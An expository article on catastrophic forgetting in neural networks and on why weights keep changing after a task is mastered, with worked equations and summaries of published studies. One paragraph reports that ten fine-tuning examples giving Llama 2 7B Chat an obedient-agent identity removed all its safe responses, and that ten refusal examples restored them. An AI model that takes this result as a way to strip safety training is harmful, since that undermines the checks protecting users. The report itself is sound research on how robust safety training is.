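# Catastrophic forgetting from continued synaptic change, and reward-modulated plasticity as cause and remedy

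## What are catastrophic forgetting and reward-modulated plasticity?

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of a learned skill when an artificial neural network's connections later change. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs, then trains on cars and planes, and can no longer tell cats from dogs. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" in 1989 because the loss was so much worse than anything seen in people, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

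Reward-modulated plasticity is a form of learning in which a connection changes according to the recent activity of the two neurons it joins, and a signal that depends on reward scales the change up or down or reverses it. Neuroscientists use such rules to model how animals learn by trial and error, and engineers have built them into chips. A rule of this kind can keep changing connections after a network already performs as well as it can, and the network may then lose the skill it learned. Reward is a suspected cause in some of these cases, and it is also the basis of a proposed remedy.

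### Networks, weights and tasks

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons after the cells that inspired them, which pass numbers to one another. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. In the simplest standard model the activity of neuron $i$ is

$$y_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

where $x_j$ is the activity of each neuron that feeds into it, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns the sum into an output. The sending neuron is "presynaptic" and the receiving one "postsynaptic", from "synapse", the biological word for the connection. Learning means changing the weights, and a plasticity rule is the formula for the change.

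A task is a set of inputs and a standard for a good response. Examples are naming the animal in a picture and eating the food that is safe. A network reaches mastery of a task when its performance can no longer improve much.

Neural networks normally use some of the same weights for different skills. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, simulated a creature that meets four foods in summer and four others in winter, half of them poisonous, and has to learn which to eat. Summer and winter foods activate different input neurons, but an ordinary network is likely to send both signals through the same hidden neurons, which lie between the inputs and a single output that determines whether the creature eats. A weight change that corrects a mistake about a winter food can then alter the response to a summer one.

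### Three families of plasticity rule

Error-driven rules need to know the right answer. The delta rule, for a single output neuron, is

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,x_i\,(y - \hat{y})$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $\hat{y}$ the network's actual output, and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. With an input of 1, a learning rate of 0.1, a target of 1 and an output of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.08. Once the output equals the target, it stops moving. Gradient descent extends the idea to networks with many layers: it defines a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the network is, and moves each weight in the direction that reduces it, $\Delta w = -\eta\,\partial L/\partial w$. This takes a good deal of information. As Tyulmankov explains, the error at one layer depends on all the errors at the layer after it, so the change at a connection depends on events elsewhere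 in the network.

Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, ask for much less. In the simplest version

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,x_j\,y_i$$

and the only information required is the activity of the two neurons at either end of the connection. Nothing in the formula refers to a correct answer or to success. If both neurons are at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight grows by 0.1 on every presentation, on the thousandth as much as on the first, whether the response was right or wrong. Left to itself the rule sends weights to infinity, which is why modellers nearly always add something to hold them down. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, draw a further consequence: since every joint activation can change a connection again, a network that stores memories this way soon fills up, and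 new memories overwrite old ones.

Reward-modulated rules keep the Hebbian ingredient and multiply it by a third factor, hence their other name, three-factor rules. Frémaux and Gerstner write the rate of change of a weight as

$$\dot{w} = M \times e$$

Here $M$ is the success signal, a single reward-dependent number that many connections receive at once, and $e$ is the eligibility trace, which belongs to one connection and records its recent activity. In a common version the trace follows

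$$\dot{e} = -\frac{e}{\tau_e} + H(\text{pre},\text{post})$$

The term $H$ represents the joint activity of the two neurons and pushes the trace away from zero, while the first term makes the trace decay over a time $\tau_e$.

The trace links neural activity to a reward that comes later. Frémaux and Gerstner use the example of an animal in a T-shaped maze that turns left at the junction and finds food. The neurons that represent the junction and those that represent the left turn are briefly active together, and the connections between them carry a trace until the food comes. The success signal then reaches all connections but changes only those that carry a trace. Models of reward learning usually let the trace last a few hundred milliseconds. If $\tau_e$ is half a second, 37 per cent of the trace remains half a second after the turn, and less than 2 per cent remains after two seconds. A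 chip design in *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026) has a sharp cut-off. Its trace is a leaky counter, and a reward that arrives after the count has run down has no effect.

Reward carries less information than a target does, because it indicates how well the network did but not which response would have been better. The network therefore has to try different responses so that the learning rule can reinforce those that lead to more reward. This process is slow, and rules that correlate activity with reward typically need thousands of trials, according to Frémaux and Gerstner.

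The signal $M$ can be the raw reward $R$, which is largest when the network succeeds every time and has the least left to learn. More often, modellers use the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. A separate part of the learner, called the critic, predicts the reward. When a reward is exactly as expected, the prediction error is zero, so it is a candidate for switching plasticity off once the network has mastered the task.

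### Interference, drift and decay

A network can lose a skill through interference, which happens when weight changes that help with one task damage performance on another. In the example of the cats and the cars, the new training objective has no term for the old task, so training changes any weight if doing so helps with the cars.

A skill can also fade because the weights themselves fade. Many models include passive decay, a term that shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction $\lambda$ at each step:

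$$\Delta w_{ij} = f(x_j, y_i) - \lambda\,w_{ij}$$

where $f$ is whatever the learning rule would otherwise do. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a weight that nothing refreshes halves in about 69 steps. Designers put this in on purpose. It keeps weights bounded, and it clears out memories nobody has used lately, which helps some memory networks avoid what Tyulmankov calls the "blackout catastrophe", where a network stores more than it can hold and then retrieves none of it.

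Drift is weight change that continues without improving any task. It can occur without a new task or a decay term. Suppose a network has mastered telling cats from dogs and still sees pictures of both every day, with a Hebbian rule switched on. Each picture changes the weights a little more, although performance has no room to improve, and the network may eventually start making mistakes. The main question below is how such drift arises and how it relates to interference. In both cases, the weight change doesn't depend on whether the old skill survives, but in interference it improves performance on another task.

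There is some general evidence that forgetting does not require a change of task. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, note that it occurs even when the training data keep coming from one unchanging source. They report it in every kind of deep learning they examined, though in a small classifier it rose steeply when new classes arrived. This evidence is only suggestive, because their measure tracks the loss of information from a network's predictions, which need not worsen performance, and because a network still in training is a different case from one that has mastered its task.

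Some researchers use "forgetting" to mean movement of the weights, others to mean a fall in performance. From here on, forgetting means the fall in performance, and drift means movement of the weights, which may or may not cause forgetting.

### How to measure forgetting

In the basic experiment, researchers train the network on task A and record its score. They then train it on task B, test it on A again with learning switched off, and compare the two scores on A.

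Learning has to be switched off during the retest, because otherwise the network may relearn A on the spot and appear to have remembered it. In their theory, Sanati and colleagues give a learner one mode of updating that can change its predictions and another, for evaluation, that may alter a counter or a memory buffer but must leave the predictions unchanged. With a reward-modulated rule, withholding the reward is not enough to stop learning. If the success signal is reward minus expected reward, withholding an expected reward makes the signal negative, and the weights still change.

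Experimenters need control runs to distinguish the possible causes of a drop in performance. After the network masters task A, one copy trains on task B, a second keeps practising A with plasticity on, and a third is left idle for the same number of steps. If the idle copy's score on A falls, that points to decay. If the practising copy's score also falls, by more than decay explains, the likely cause is drift. Without these controls, an experimenter who sees performance on A collapse after training on B will attribute the whole drop to B.

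The usual score comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. If $a_{l,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $l$, then forgetting of task $j$ after task $k$ is

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

or the best past accuracy minus the present accuracy. Suppose accuracy on the first of four tasks goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as training proceeds. Forgetting is 0.3, because the network once stood at 0.8. An older measure, backward transfer, starts from the accuracy straight after the task's own training and gives a loss of 0.2, so the improvement that came with the second task disappears from view. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes the same starting point as backward transfer for agents that learn from reward, with success rates in place of accuracies. Both versions remain in use, and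 *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports the two side by side.

Forgetting scores also depend on how the network is tested. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a network that learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. If the network is told which pair a digit comes from, it chooses between two labels; otherwise it must choose among ten, which is much harder. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that part of an accuracy drop in such settings comes from confusion between similar classes, which the standard measure counts as forgetting. This seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of comparing forgetting scores across studies that use different tests.

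Average scores also hide the difference between forgetting an old task and failing to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that has forgotten the first task and scores 0 per cent on it, but 100 on the second, has the same average as one that scores 100 on the first task and 0 on the second because it never learned it.

Measuring retention as a percentage of the original score can make a network that learned little appear to remember well, which matters when someone proposes to prevent forgetting by learning less. If a task has two possible answers, guessing scores 50 per cent, and a network that never learned anything would stay there and retain 100 per cent of its score. A network that reaches 95 per cent and later falls to 75 retains 79 per cent of its score. Another that reaches only 55 per cent and falls to 52 retains 95 per cent, even though it has lost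 three of the five points it had gained above chance.

Subtracting scores does not solve this problem. *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (Wang, Michel and colleagues, 2023) compares two imaginary learners on five tasks, where the weaker always scores exactly half as much as the stronger. The stronger learner's scores drop by 12.5 points on average and the weaker's by 6.25, so the weaker seems to forget less. Relative forgetting, which measures the loss as a share of what each had learned, is 42 per cent for both. That comparison is fairer, but it hides the stronger learner's higher scores. Wang and colleagues therefore also report learning accuracy, the score on each task immediately after training on it. They suggest that final accuracy is roughly learning accuracy times the share retained. For the stronger learner, this estimate gives 11.6 per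 cent, while the true figure is 10 per cent.

Chaudhry and colleagues had already proposed a companion measure, intransigence, for the same reason. It is the accuracy that a reference network reaches on a task when it trains on all the data at once, minus the accuracy of the tested network just after it learns that task in sequence. Methods that keep the weights from changing tend to score well on forgetting and badly on intransigence.

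Catastrophic forgetting reflects the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network must be plastic enough to learn new skills and stable enough to keep its old ones. Both depend on the same weights, so restricting weight changes to protect an old skill tends to make a new one harder to learn, while allowing them puts the old skill at risk.

Stability in this sense still allows change, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) states explicitly. It also distinguishes catastrophic forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which the accumulated effects of earlier learning leave a network less and less able to learn. A reward signal that permanently shut off plasticity once a skill was mastered would protect that skill but prevent the network from acquiring another, so a workable reward signal must let learning resume when a new task begins.

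## Why does learning a new task overwrite an old one?

Interference happens because training on a new task changes the network without regard to its performance on the old one. The network can therefore lose a skill even when it has enough capacity for both tasks. A single neuron with two inputs is enough to show how this happens.

### A network with two weights

Let the output be the dot product of the weights and the inputs, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). If the weights start at zero, the delta rule raises both by the same amount, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is correct.

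Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). The network outputs 0.5, so the rule lowers $w_1$. It doesn't change $w_2$, because it multiplies the error by the input and the second input is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ shrinks by a tenth at each step, to 0.45 after one step, 0.17 after ten, and eventually 0. With weights of (0, 0.5), the network performs B perfectly, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

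The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, so the network did not lack capacity. Reaching them required an increase in $w_2$, which only an error on A could have caused. Training on B included no examples of A, so the rule had no term for that error.

Every pair of weights that solves A lies on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and every pair that solves B lies on the line $w_1 = 0$. Only (0, 1), where the lines cross, solves both. Training on B moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) straight to the nearest point on B's line, (0, 0.5), which is not on A's. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, describe large networks in the same way: a weight setting that solves a new task is not guaranteed to solve the old one.

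The damage depends on how the two tasks' inputs overlap. Suppose B had used the input (1, −1) with a target of 1. This input is orthogonal to A's, meaning their dot product is zero: $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$. The network at first outputs 0 for B, and the delta rule then raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by equal amounts until the weights reach (1, 0). The network now outputs 1 for B and still outputs 1 for A, even though the weights moved further than before, by 0.71 instead of 0.5. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, noted that in most networks with a single layer of weights, orthogonal inputs are enough to eliminate interference, whatever outputs the new task requires.

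### How much damage a weight change does

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Let $L_A$ be the loss on task A and $g_A$ its gradient, the list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. A step of gradient descent on task B is $\Delta w = -\eta\,g_B$. If the step is small, the change in A's loss is A's gradient times the displacement:

$$\Delta L_A \approx g_A \cdot \Delta w = -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

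Practice on B improves A when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their dot product is positive, and makes A worse when they point in opposing directions. Kortge used this kind of dot product to measure how quickly a weight change reduces an error, and noted that half of all directions reduce the error, although only one reduces it fastest. This leaves some freedom to choose a direction that spares older memories.

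For the two-weight neuron the formula can be taken apart. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\hat{y})^2$ and the error $e = y - \hat{y}$, it becomes

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; e_A\, e_B\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

The more the inputs of two tasks overlap, the more learning one affects performance on the other. Learning one helps the other if their errors have the same sign, as when both tasks need a higher output, and interferes if the signs are opposite.

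If the network has fully learned A, $g_A$ is zero and so is the first-order effect. The first step on B therefore does A little harm, and in the example A's output falls only from 1 to 0.95. But A now has an error with the opposite sign to B's, so the two gradients conflict from the second step onward.

To find the total damage, expand A's loss around its minimum. The slope there is zero, so the first term that matters is the curvature:

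$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H_A\, \Delta w = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i^2$$

Here $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. Its eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions in weight space; $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along the $i$th direction, and $c_i$ is the distance the weights have moved along it. The damage is half the sum, over all directions, of curvature times squared distance.

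In the example, the curvature of A's loss is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Training on B moved the weights by (−0.5, 0), which splits evenly between the two directions, with a squared distance of 0.125 in each. This raises A's loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.125 = 0.125$, exactly the loss for answering 0.5 when the target is 1. The orthogonal task moved the weights by (0.5, −0.5). The squared distance is twice as large, but the movement is entirely along the flat direction, so it does not increase A's loss.

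Moving the weights in a given direction can harm performance on A only if it changes the network's output on A's inputs. In a linear network, moving in any direction orthogonal to all of A's inputs leaves those outputs unchanged. With 1,000 weights and ten independent inputs, there are 990 independent directions of this kind. Networks with several layers have flat directions too, but the curvature can change as the weights move, so a direction that is harmless for a short step may become harmful further on. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known protective method, penalises changes to weights according to an estimate of this curvature.

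Free directions alone don't protect A, because B's gradient isn't biased towards them. In a linear network, that gradient lies along B's own inputs. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) shows that fully training such a network on a new task replaces the part of the old weights that lies along the new inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-weight case, training replaces $w_1$ and keeps $w_2$.

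### The experiments that revealed the problem

McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 experiments showed that new learning can wipe out old learning in networks of this kind. Researchers had long known that the one disturbs the other, but many had thought the effect was mild. The experiments first taught a network the 17 sums that involve adding 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then taught it the 17 sums that involve adding 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20 per cent within five training trials on the new ones, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero after fifteen. In the first trials the network even got much worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, although it was still practising them because they appear in both sets.

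Their second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they knew the second. The network lost almost all recall of the first list before it gave any correct answer from the second. This is the hard case according to the formula above, since the two lists share syllables but call for different answers. The only difference between the network's inputs for the same syllable in the two lists was an extra signal marking which list was in use.

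McCloskey and Cohen tried to prevent the forgetting by varying the number of hidden neurons and the learning rate, freezing some of the weights, changing the target values and training longer on the first list. None of this helped enough. The failure of extra neurons fits the two-weight example, where a solution to both tasks existed but training did not lead to it.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a different task. The networks had to reproduce each input pattern at the output, and a close match was treated as recognition that the pattern had appeared in training. They were trained on items one after another (eight in the version Kortge later used for comparison) and then tested on all of them. Learning a single item afterwards seriously damaged memory for well-learned ones. As training went on, the networks also often became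 worse at telling trained items from new ones, which does not happen in people.

Kortge's simulations suggest that part of this severity came from the design of Ratcliff's networks. A network of the same general type, with 32 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 32 outputs, learned 15 random patterns in turn and forgot much less than Ratcliff's. Kortge gave two likely reasons. Ratcliff's networks began with smaller weights, and their neurons had activities between 0 and 1, while Kortge's ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The activity range matters because it changes the dot product between patterns. Two random patterns of 32 ones and zeros have eight ones in common on average, so their dot product averages 8. If the values are 0.5 and −0.5 instead, agreements and disagreements tend to cancel, and the average is zero.

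Forgetting became even worse when Kortge made the patterns more alike. Each pattern was a copy of one prototype with a quarter of its elements flipped, so any two patterns matched on about 62 per cent of their elements instead of half. Making the network four times as large did not reduce forgetting. A modified learning rule, which changed weights based only on the parts of an input that the network could not yet reproduce, largely prevented forgetting but slowed learning of each pattern.

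### Overlapping representations

Two inputs that look quite different, like the summer and winter foods, may still produce similar activity in the hidden layer. French (1991) argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that this overlap is the direct cause of catastrophic forgetting. In gradient descent, the change to a weight is proportional to the activity of the neuron that feeds it. If a hidden neuron is nearly inactive for the new input, its outgoing weights stay almost unchanged and preserve what the old task stored in them.

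French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of their two activities at each hidden neuron and averaging over the neurons. If one input produces the activities (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.3. Most of it comes from the third neuron, which both inputs activate strongly.

To test the idea, French added a sharpening step to ordinary training, which made the few most active hidden neurons slightly more active and all the others slightly less active. The network had eight inputs, eight hidden neurons and eight outputs. It learned eleven associations, then a new one, and then had to relearn one of the original eleven. Relearning took an ordinary network 330 training cycles on average over twenty runs. It took 81 cycles with one neuron sharpened, 53 with two and 175 with three. With four or five,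 the advantage disappeared.

Counting the possible combinations helps explain the best value. With eight neurons, there are only eight ways to choose one highly active neuron, too few for eleven associations, but 28 ways to choose two. French suggested using the smallest number of highly active neurons that gives every input its own combination.

Low overlap limits generalisation. A lookup table stores every item separately, so it never suffers interference, but it can't use what it stores about one item to respond to a similar one. Networks generalise because similar inputs share neurons and weights, but this sharing also exposes them to interference. French expected sharpening to weaken generalisation but had not yet measured by how much.

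French also took interference to be proportional to overlap, and that goes too far. The formula for the two-weight neuron contains the errors as well as the overlap, so overlapping tasks that call for compatible answers should cause little trouble. Hiratani's analysis bears this out. It describes a pair of tasks by two correlations, $\rho_a$ between their input features and $\rho_b$ between the outputs they require, and finds that retention of the first task after training on the second is on average

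$$R = 1 - \rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

An $R$ of 1 means that the network has lost nothing, and 0 means that it does no better on the old task than before it learned anything. $R$ is 1 when the two tasks have unrelated inputs, whatever the outputs, and also when both inputs and outputs are identical, because the tasks are then the same. When the inputs are identical but the outputs are unrelated, $R$ is −1. The network then makes twice the error of an untrained one, because it gives the new task's answers to the old task's inputs. McCloskey and Cohen's word lists came close to this last case.

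The formula is based on a linear network and randomly generated tasks, but Hiratani found the same pattern in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. The network retained the first task well when the second task scrambled the pixels, but its performance on the first task fell below chance when the second task kept the images and changed the required answers.

### Why mixing the tasks prevents the loss

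If training alternates between A and B, the error on A affects the weight updates again. Suppose the two-weight neuron starts at (0.5, 0.5) again, with a learning rate of 0.1, and is trained on B and A in turn. Each presentation of B lowers $w_1$. This makes A's answer too low, so the next presentation of A raises both weights a little. The next B lowers $w_1$ by more than A raised it but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so $w_1$ keeps falling while $w_2$ slowly rises. A's answer falls to about 0.88 after eight rounds and then recovers. After a hundred rounds the weights are about (0.01, 0.99), close to the joint solution that training on B alone could never reach.

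In terms of gradients, mixed training follows $g_A + g_B$. The change in A's loss for a small step is then

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_A\rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B\big)$$

The first term in the brackets always pushes the weights toward better performance on A, and it grows as A gets worse. The weights stop changing only where the two gradients cancel. If some setting of the weights solves both tasks, both gradients are zero there, though in a large network training may not find it. If no setting solves both, the result is a compromise between the two tasks.

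Mixing is slow, whereas $w_1$ alone would have fallen by half in seven steps of training on B. It also requires examples of A or a substitute for them, which replay methods are meant to supply. People seem to manage without mixing. Flesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to choose trees for two gardens, using a rule about leaves for one and a rule about branches for the other. Those who practised one rule for hundreds of trials before starting on the other did better in a final mixed test than those who had switched between rules throughout. A standard network shows the reverse. One explanation is that the brain assigns the two rules to separate patterns of activity from the start, so learning one barely affects the other.

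### Erased, or only out of reach?

A network can perform worse on an old task and still retain some of what it learned. In the two-weight example, half of the old solution remains because $w_2$ did not change, so the network would relearn A faster than an untrained one. French's measure, the number of cycles needed to relearn, detects this remaining knowledge, which a plain test score misses.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a large language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and finally trained it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

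To find out whether the damaged model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The practice questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero. After this retraining, the model from 150 steps into the new task scored nearly 100 per cent, and the model from the end of that task scored 96 per cent. The early steps had disrupted the model's way of answering but left the facts largely intact. At the start of the new task, the loss gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, which is consistent with this explanation.

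Zheng and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Ten examples that taught Llama 2 7B Chat to take on the identity of an obedient agent cut its rate of safe responses on a standard test from 100 per cent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99 per cent. Ten examples are unlikely to have rebuilt everything the original safety training put in place, so most of it had presumably survived.

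Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explained how stored facts can become inaccessible and then return without any practice. They trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with separate lists of possible answers. They then trained it, without any examples from A, on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly.

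Their explanation uses the same overlap as the two-weight example. In a simplified memory model, each fact has a key, which represents the question, and the network turns the key into an internal state from which it reads off the answer. For an old fact $a$ and $n$ new facts $b$, the state of the old fact moves at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

where $k$ is a key and $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on a new fact with respect to its own state. All questions about, say, home towns have similar wording, so their keys share a common part. Early in training the new facts also produce similar errors, because all their answers come from one list. The states of all the old facts therefore shift together in one direction, towards the new answers. The differences between the old facts survive, but the output layer now favours the wrong list.

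The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in language models that rescales every internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another, which eventually hampers the new facts too. Once the model has learned the new facts' individual answers, further training reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed normalisation from the simplified model, the collapse was permanent. When they drew the new answers from both lists, there was a slow decline but no collapse. They regard this decline as true forgetting, and it comes from changes specific to individual facts, which overlap less but accumulate.

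Palit and colleagues also tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. When they trained it on new facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed and then recovered, but when they trained it on real products and their makers, recall never recovered. They then removed from each weight matrix's change the single direction that accounted for most of it. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Even the decline that looked permanent was therefore mostly a loss of access to the facts. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, and it did not undo the slow erosion.

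*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in small models trained first on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on sequences produced without some of its rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training. This agreement is encouraging, though most of the evidence comes from invented data well suited to the question. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and their invented people and real products differ in more ways than the one they credit for the recovery.

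## Why do weights keep changing after a task is mastered?

In the previous section's experiments, the network lost its old skill after training switched to another task. Weights can also keep changing when the task stays the same and the network already performs it perfectly. A weight stops changing only where its plasticity rule gives a change of zero, and for many rules that point depends little on how well the network performs the task.

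### Hebbian growth

A neuron with a single input that is always 1 and a weight of 0.5 has already mastered the task of outputting 0.5. The delta rule changes the weight in proportion to the input times the error. The error here is zero, so the weight stays at 0.5 however long practice continues.

The Hebbian rule multiplies the input by the output instead. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first presentation adds 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the weight. That makes the output slightly larger, so the next presentation adds slightly more, and the weight grows by 1 per cent each time:

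$$w_n = 0.5 \times 1.01^n$$

After 100 presentations the weight is about 1.35, and after 200 it is about 3.66. If the weight had started at 0.1, it would have reached the correct value after about 162 presentations and then kept growing past it.

Reversing the sign of the learning rate gives an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens the connection between neurons that are active together. The weight still changes under this rule, shrinking to about 0.18 after 100 presentations.

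Nor does passive decay help much. With a decay rate $\lambda$, the change for an input $x$ becomes

$$\Delta w = (\eta x^2 - \lambda)\,w$$

If the input is 1 and the decay rate equals the learning rate, the weight stops changing, whether or not its value is correct. An input of 2 makes the growth term four times as large, so a decay rate that balances growth at one input size doesn't balance it at another.

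Whether the growth does harm depends on the task. If a creature eats whenever the output is above zero, a weight of 1.35 works as well as 0.5. But with several inputs, some weights grow faster than others, which can change the decision.

### Growth that stops in the wrong place

The standard cure for runaway growth is to normalise the weights, which means keeping their overall size fixed. Oja's rule, from 1982, does this by adding a decay term that strengthens with the output:

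$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(x_i\,y - y^2\,w_i)$$

In the one-input example, the rule becomes $\Delta w = \eta\,w\,(1 - w^2)$. The weight climbs from 0.5 to about 0.84 in 100 presentations and eventually settles at 1, but the output is then twice the target.

Tyulmankov explains that with several inputs, the weights settle on the first principal component, the direction along which the inputs vary most. Suppose two independent inputs both average zero, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. The task is to report the second input, and the network has mastered it with weights of (0, 1).

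On average, Oja's rule does not change these exact weights. But any single presentation can push $w_1$ slightly away from zero, and the rule then enlarges it by about 3 per cent per presentation at a learning rate of 0.01. A deviation of 0.01 grows into the dominant weight within a few hundred presentations. The weights end up at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), where the output carries no information about the second input. The network has then lost its skill completely, even though it was given no new task and its weights did not grow out of control.

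A different task with the same inputs would have led to the same final weights. The rule is useful for compressing data, where the designer wants the direction of greatest variation, but it preserves a skill only if the skill happens to depend on that direction.

### Gradient descent after the last mistake

Gradient descent does refer to the task, and with a squared error it stops once every answer is exactly right. Networks that choose between categories usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, the loss is $-\log p$. With two categories, $p$ depends on the network's summed evidence $u$ for the correct one:

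$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = 1 - p$$

The weight update is proportional to $1 - p$. It shrinks as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero, because no finite $u$ makes $p$ equal to 1.

The weight grows slowly. With one input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight takes about 9,000 steps to rise from 4.6 to 6.9, which takes $p$ from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Raising the weight by another 2.3 takes about 90,000 steps.

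Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens for any linear classifier whose training examples can all be classified correctly. No finite setting of the weights minimises the loss, and after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the categories by the widest margin and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends the result to training on randomly chosen examples: with a fixed learning rate, the weights always grow without limit.

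Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on small photographs. Between the 2,000th and the 4,000th pass through the data, it made no mistakes on the training images, yet the overall size of its weights rose from 25.9 to 27.5. Its error rate on new images barely changed, from 8.92 to 8.9 per cent, and was well below the 12.4 per cent measured after 50 passes. The continued change did not harm the practised skill here and probably helped it. Someone judging mastery by the loss on new images would have thought the network was getting worse, because that loss more than doubled over the whole run, from 0.52 to 1.18. It rose because larger weights made the remaining mistakes more confident.

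In practice, rounding can stop the growth as an unintended side effect, but only long after the task is mastered. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and once the evidence for the correct category is about 17 units ahead, standard 32-bit arithmetic gives a loss of exactly zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse. In its experiments, the collapse came earlier with 16-bit numbers and later with 64-bit ones, and the later it came, the better the networks performed on new data. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) describes the same problem in networks trained far past the point of fitting their data.

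### Noise

Large networks normally train by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. If the network fits every example exactly and the loss is a squared error, every step is zero and the weights stop changing. Otherwise individual batches keep changing the weights, even when the average change across batches is zero.

Suppose the neuron with one input now has to predict a target that is 0 or 1 at random, so its best answer is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the delta rule moves a weight of 0.5 up or down by 0.005 at every presentation. The weight never settles, but on average the updates pull it back toward 0.5, and it ends up fluctuating around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

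Noisy rewards also keep weights changing after a task is mastered. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, evolved plasticity rules for simulated agents that had to predict the value of food from its ingredients. The evolved rule was a delta rule with the reward as its target. Once the weights match the true values, their average change is zero, but random errors in the reward keep moving them. The noisier the reward, the lower the learning rate that evolved. When the noise was high and the food values changed little over an agent's life, the rate fell to about zero, because learning would have done the agent more harm than good. Delayed rewards add more random change to the weights.

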